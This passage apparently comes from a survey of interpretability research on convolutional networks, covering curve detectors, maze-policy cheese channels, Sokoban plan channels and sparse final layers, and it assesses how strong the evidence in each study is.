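The penalty λ can change which features an autoencoder finds. One channel in InceptionV1 responds to curves in two very different orientations, and Gorton's autoencoder split it into a detector for each orientation and a third for both. Gorton suspected that the third was an error and trained two more autoencoders with a higher penalty. The double detector became weaker and the single ones stronger. This fits the suspicion, but it also means that whether we conclude the network has a double-curve feature depends on the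 penalty the experimenter chose.

A feature that looks meaningful may not reflect anything the network has learned. Hesse and colleagues cite a 2025 paper titled *Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers*. A transformer with random weights hasn't learned any features, so interpretable results from one could come partly from patterns in the data.

Removing features from the network is a better way to choose between dictionaries than judging how natural they look. Bağcı and colleagues tried this in LLaVA-OneVision, a model that describes images. They suppressed the units that most supported one object, such as a cake, and checked whether the model still mentioned that object and the others in the picture. The table shows settings at which each method removed the target object from about half of the captions, across 2,955 image-object pairs.

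| Units suppressed | Target object removed | Other objects kept |
|---|---|---|
| Original units | 55% | 41% |
| Matching pursuit autoencoder | 53% | 60% |
| DUNE subunits | 54% | 67% |

This is a direct test of specificity, and both kinds of learned feature did better than the original units. Even the best method, though, removed the target from only about half of the captions and lost a third of the other objects, so the learned features still overlap a good deal. The comparison is a bit rough, because each row is one of 45 settings tried on the same images and the strength of the suppression differs between rows. LLaVA-OneVision also isn't a convolutional network.

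## Where have small sets of channels worked as explanations?

Learned directions often have clearer meanings than single channels, but some of the most convincing explanations of image networks still rely on particular channels. In the best-known examples, the channels represent curves in photographs, the position of a piece of cheese in a maze, and planned moves in a puzzle game. Other researchers have built networks in which each answer depends on only a few channels.

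### Ten channels for curves

In *Curve Detectors* (2020), Cammarata, Goh and colleagues studied ten channels in mixed3b, an early layer of InceptionV1. Each channel responds most strongly to curves of one orientation, and its response fades as the curve turns away. The researchers chose curves partly because a computer can easily draw them, and partly because the layer is close enough to the input for a person to trace every connection back to the pixels.

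A network needs more than one channel to represent an orientation. Suppose a channel computes max(0, cos(θ − θⱼ)), where θ is the orientation of the curve and θⱼ is the channel's preferred orientation. If θⱼ is 0°, an activation of 0.5 could mean a curve at 60° or at −60°. A second channel with a preferred orientation of 90° has an activation of 0.87 for the curve at 60° and 0 for the curve at −60°, so the two activations together determine the orientation.

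Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, to find out what one of the ten channels responds to. The images came in equal numbers from every level of activation, so the test covered weak responses as well as the strongest ones. Nearly all the images that activated the channel strongly contained a curve of the right orientation.

Strong activations are rare, though, and the channel is active at all in only 11% of cases. When Cammarata and colleagues weighted each level of activation by its size and frequency, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total. They attribute the rest to noise and to faint curves missed by the person labelling the images. When they checked which channels in the layer below had contributed, they found faint curves in many of the images labelled "unrelated". Their explanation is plausible, but reinterpreting the labels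 weakens the test a little, since the labels were meant to be an independent check.

Testing the channels on drawn curves avoids the labelling problem. Some simple drawings raised the channels' activations as much as 24 standard deviations above their average on photographs. Changing a curve's colour or filling it in made little difference, and the more Cammarata and colleagues rounded off an angle, the more strongly it activated the channels. When they rotated photographs, one channel's response faded as the next one's grew. But tiny changes in a drawing's orientation or radius sometimes changed the activation by several standard deviations, so the description "detects curves" predicts a channel's typical response better than its response to any particular image.

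### Reading the weights

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) lists seven arguments that these channels detect curves. Four rely on photographs, drawings, rotated images and images generated to activate the channels. The other three rely on the connections between channels.

The first argument is about how the network builds the curve detectors. Each one gets its input mainly from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in earlier layers. A 5×5 grid of weights connects a simple curve detector to the full one with the same orientation, and the large positive weights lie along an arc. The full detector therefore adds up evidence for short pieces of curve arranged along a longer curve. The second argument is that the next layer uses the curve detectors to build detectors for circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes, as one would expect.

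This reading of the weights is approximate because Olah and colleagues multiplied together the weights of the two convolutions between the layers, ignoring the ReLU that separates them. They also say they don't understand the role of many of the smaller weights.

As its last argument, *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) presents a reconstruction of InceptionV1's curve-detecting circuit. A person chose the weights by hand, without copying them from InceptionV1. The reconstruction combines edges into lines, lines into simple curves, and simple curves into full curve detectors. It has about 50,000 parameters, but most of them belong to rotated copies of the same few patterns, so a person has far fewer to understand. On drawn curves with a range of radii and orientations, its channels responded much like the original ones. They worked less well with colours and textures.

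The hand-made circuit follows a method that Olah and colleagues had found by reading InceptionV1's weights, and its response matches the original's, so the two results support each other. A matching response alone wouldn't be enough, because two networks can compute the same thing in different ways. A stricter test would replace the original channels in InceptionV1 with the artificial ones and measure how well the network still classifies photographs.

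None of the seven arguments involves removing the curve detectors. Cammarata and colleagues claim that curves cause the channels to be active, not that the channels cause the network's answers. The connections to circle and spiral detectors suggest that the network uses the curve detectors, but other channels might supply the same information if they were missing. The evidence that these channels detect curves is excellent, but whether the network needs them to recognize any particular class remains an open question.

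### Is ten the right number?

Even for the best-studied set of channels, the curve detectors in InceptionV1, it is unclear exactly which channels belong. Curve detectors appear in four consecutive layers. One of these layers, mixed3b, also has "double curve" channels that help to fill the gaps between the ten orientations its curve detectors cover. In the next layer, some apparent curve detectors respond mainly to the tops of cups and pans, so whether to include them is a matter of judgement.

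Gorton later used sparse autoencoders to find features for orientations that no single channel covered. Channels may still work better as explanations for curves than for most features, because curve detectors were especially common among the features that Gorton found concentrated in the layer's 5×5 branch.

More recent work questions whether separate detectors are the right unit at all. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, argue that both the channels and the autoencoder features cut one continuous variable, orientation, into arbitrary slices. Their method represents a layer's activations as

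x ≈ Σ_g z_g · D_g

where each D_g is a block of several directions and z_g gives the position within that block. Only a few blocks can be active at once, but within an active block the position can vary freely. An ordinary sparse autoencoder is similar to the special case with one direction per block.

In InceptionV1, a single block was active for curves of every orientation. As a drawn curve rotated through 360°, the block's contribution traced a closed loop. Fel and colleagues split this loop into waves that repeat once, twice, three times and so on per rotation. The first three accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. The wave that repeats twice has the same value for a curve and the same curve rotated by 180°, which may explain why some curve channels in earlier layers respond to both.

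Ten evenly spaced channels that each computed max(0, cos(θ − θⱼ)) would also trace a loop, with 84% of its variance in the first wave and 15% in the second. Narrower responses would put more of the variance into the higher waves. The waves therefore don't show that the block contains information the ten channels lack. The block is a simpler description, because it replaces ten detectors with one variable. It also makes the number ten look less important, since eight or twelve channels could cover the same loop.

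Fel and colleagues also tested their method on artificial data made by adding up known shapes, such as circles and spheres. Blocks recovered between 93% and 97% of each shape's variance, while an ordinary sparse autoencoder recovered about 53%. Because the researchers built the data to fit the assumptions behind blocks, the test shows that sparse autoencoders can split a continuous variable. It doesn't show how often real networks contain such variables.

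Curve detectors also appear in networks other than InceptionV1. Olah and colleagues found them in every sizeable vision network they examined carefully, and *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a vision transformer that builds them from line detectors, much as InceptionV1 does. The general explanation therefore seems to transfer to other networks, though the particular channels can't.

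### Eleven channels for a piece of cheese

By contrast, the evidence from mazes comes mainly from changing channels and observing the effects. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network with 15 convolutional layers that moves a mouse through a maze. At each step, the network receives a picture of the maze and outputs a probability for each of five actions. During training, the mouse earned a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always near the top right corner.

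When the cheese is not in the corner, the mouse sometimes still goes to the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split, it reached the cheese 71.4% of the time. The network seems to have learned two goals, reaching the cheese and reaching the corner, and Mini and colleagues looked for the channels responsible for the cheese goal.

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each with a 16×16 grid of positions. Mini and colleagues moved the cheese around and picked out, by eye, 11 channels whose activations moved with it. This way of choosing channels isn't very rigorous, but their later tests measured the mouse's behaviour, so they didn't depend on the same visual judgement.

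The main test replaced the activations of the 11 channels with those from a different maze. If the channels represent only the position of the cheese, this should affect the network's choices only when the cheese is in a different place in the second maze. Over 200 mazes, the most likely action at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

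The 40% figure is better than it may sound, because the same first step is often right for two different cheese positions, and the mouse sometimes heads for the corner wherever the cheese is. The 11% means that the channels also carry other information about the maze, or that they fit poorly with the rest of the layer after a swap. The "capital city" neurons in Yavuz's language model failed this kind of test, whereas the cheese channels clearly carry information that changes from maze to maze.

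### Steering the mouse

Mini and colleagues also edited channel 55 directly, setting the activation at one position to +5.5, as if there were cheese there. The mouse then often went to that part of the maze, although they had changed only one of the layer's 32,768 activations. They had chosen 5.5 by trying different values on a single maze.

To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and calculated how likely the mouse was to go straight to the chosen square. If the right actions along the path have probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, the score is

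(p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n)

A two-step path with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 has a score of √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. On 13×13 mazes, editing channel 55 alone gave an average score of 0.647 over all reachable squares, and editing all 11 channels gave 0.695.

These scores are not success rates. The mouse has less than a 0.1% chance of exactly following a 20-step path with a score of 0.695, although it can also take a wrong step, turn back and still arrive. The unedited network would also score fairly high for squares near the route to the top right corner, and the edits worked less well for targets further from that route.

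Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network also tracks the cheese outside the 11 channels. They may be right, but the edits were also crude, since real cheese changes each channel at several positions and by different amounts. A fairer comparison would copy the 11 channels' activations from the same maze with cheese on the target square.

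To test the effect of removing information about the cheese, Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the layer's activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. They then subtracted this vector while the mouse moved through the maze. In 100 mazes, this made the mouse much less likely to head for the cheese at the fork.

Part of this result is guaranteed. At the starting square, subtracting the vector gives exactly the activations the network would have without cheese, so the mouse has to behave as if there were none. More interestingly, the same vector still works after the mouse has moved, and can even work in another maze. Strangely, adding the vector didn't make the mouse seek the cheese more.

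Subtracting the cheese vector doesn't test whether the 11 channels are necessary, because the vector covers all 128. A direct test would remove only the cheese information from those 11 and leave the other 117 unchanged. If the mouse still found the cheese, the rest of the layer would have to contain the cheese's position too. The similar scores for one channel and for 11 suggest that the 11 largely duplicate one another, and Mini and colleagues describe the network's representation of the goal as redundant.

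### Channels that hold a plan

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish, and planning ahead helps. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent convolutional network that learned the game from rewards alone. A recurrent network keeps a set of activations, its hidden state, and updates it repeatedly with the same weights.

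Certain channels of the hidden state, called path channels, contain moves that the network will make later. Each position in a channel corresponds to a place in the level, so one can read the planned route from these channels.

The filters between path channels extend the plan. In a simplified example, a box is on square 1 of a straight corridor and its target is on square 7, so someone has to push it right from each of squares 1 to 6. A "push right" channel starts with an activation of 1 at square 1. A filter with a weight of 1 at u = −1 reads the square to the left, so it copies this activation to square 2 in the first update and square 3 in the second. Over the same two updates, a filter with its weight at u = +1 copies activation from square 6 to squares 5 and 4, which completes the route.

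Taufeeque and colleagues report that the network builds its plans this way in both directions, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative values. When a route reaches an obstacle, the same filters carry the negative value back along the route and erase its last few steps, so another route can replace it.

The filters support this explanation much better than a match between activations and later moves would. If a channel stands for pushes to the right, its filters should shift activations one square to the right or left, while the filters of a mislabeled channel would probably shift them in some other direction. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the filters encode the change of position that each action causes. But they call their account partial, and we can't tell from activations and weights alone whether the network could plan without a particular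 path channel.

### Networks built to use few channels

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by changing the network. In an ordinary ResNet-50, nearly all of the last 2,048 channels have a non-zero weight in every class score. Wong, Santurkar and Madry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, fit a new final layer to a trained network's features so that most of the weights are exactly zero. They use a method called the elastic net, which in its usual form minimises

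classification loss + λ · [α · Σ|w| + ½(1 − α) · Σw²]

The sums run over all the weights, and α lies between 0 and 1. A higher λ leaves fewer channels per class and usually lowers accuracy somewhat. *Take 5* (2023) is one of the papers that aim for about five features per class.

The new layer replaces the old one, so the explanation applies to the network that people will use. Like any newly trained classifier, the new layer reveals little about the original.

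In such a network, a few channels are almost by definition sufficient to produce a class's score. If a class has five channels with non-zero weights, switching off the other 2,043 doesn't change its score. Removing one of the five lowers the score by exactly that channel's activation times its weight.

The network's answer is harder to explain than a single score, because it depends on which class scores highest. Explaining why "hognose snake" scored higher than another kind of snake requires the channels of both classes, which could be ten instead of five. Classes also share channels. With 1,000 classes and five channels each, the average channel would serve about 2.4 classes if all 2,048 channels were in use, and 100 classes if the network had only 50 channels. Reducing the total number of channels means there are fewer to inspect, but it makes each one less specific.

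The elastic net also makes the best set of weights unique as long as α is below 1, but this is because of the penalty and not because the task requires the chosen channels. Suppose two channels are identical and a class needs a total weight of 2 on them. The first part of the penalty is the same for weights of 2 and 0 as for 1 and 1, because both add up to 2. The second part is smaller for 1 and 1, because 1² + 1² = 2 and 2² = 4. The method therefore keeps both channels, whereas a search for the smallest set would pick one arbitrarily.

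### Few or meaningful?

A small number of features doesn't make a network understandable. In the extreme case, someone could treat each class score as a feature and add a final layer that copies it. Every class would then depend on exactly one feature, with no loss of accuracy, but this wouldn't explain how the network recognises snakes, for example.

Wong and colleagues' method can't do this, because it doesn't change the backbone. A method that also trains the backbone could come close. Making classes share features prevents each feature from simply being a class score, but the features could still be an arbitrary code. Twenty features have 15,504 subsets of five, so each of 1,000 classes could have its own subset even if no feature corresponded to anything a person would recognise.

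The meaning of the features therefore has to be tested separately. Wong and colleagues designed experiments in which people predict what the network will do, spot when it relies on a misleading correlation, or check explanations of its mistakes. Predicting the network's answer on new images is a good test of understanding if people see the images but not the activations. Anyone who sees five activations and five weights can add up the products without knowing what the channels detect.

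### Why these cases worked

The table rates the evidence for three of the cases against the five tests. The last column is based on the assumption that a network has about five channels for each class.

| Test | Curve detectors | Cheese channels | Few channels per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Open: the seven arguments don't include removal | Partial: swapping their activations often changes the action | Easy to calculate for each score |
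| Sufficiency | Open | Partial: edits steer the mouse, but real cheese works better | Guaranteed for each score |
| Specificity | Good for what activates them, open for what they affect | Fairly good: little effect if the cheese is in the same place | Depends on how many classes share a channel |
| Content | Strong | Strong | Needs a separate test |
| Uniqueness | Doubtful: other directions describe curves as well or better | Doubtful: one channel does nearly as well as 11 | Depends on the penalty |

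The curve, maze and Sokoban explanations all concern simple spatial variables, such as an angle or a position, which experimenters can change while keeping everything else the same. They can easily turn a drawn curve by ten degrees or move the cheese by three squares. They can't adjust how much a photograph looks like a ski resort as cleanly, so even a good object detector, like the airplane channel in VGG-16, is harder to test.

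Convolutional networks are also particularly well suited to representing positions. A channel is already a grid, so it can represent where something is without further encoding, and a filter can move that information by one square with a single large weight. This helps explain why people could read the cheese channels by eye and the Sokoban network's plan from its filters. Concepts such as "dangerous" or "expensive" have no natural place on a grid.

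The maze and Sokoban networks also have narrow tasks. A maze contains walls, a mouse and perhaps some cheese, so a channel whose activations move with the cheese could represent little else. InceptionV1 has to recognise 1,000 classes, but its curve detectors are close to the input, where features are still simple. Deeper in the same network, Olah and colleagues found a channel that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If two connected channels each had five unrelated meanings, a single weight between them would link 25 different pairs of meanings.

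In the curve and Sokoban studies, researchers also examined the weights. Activations show what tends to be present when a channel is active, while weights show how the network computes the channel and how the next layers use it. An explanation that fits both is much less likely to be a coincidence. The maze study relied on editing activations instead, which gives better evidence that the channels affect behaviour but reveals less about how the network finds the cheese.

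These are also cases that researchers chose because they looked promising, so we can't tell from them how often a small set of channels would explain a behaviour picked at random. They also took a lot of effort. Cammarata and colleagues expected to understand the ten curve detectors in a week, but spent months on them.
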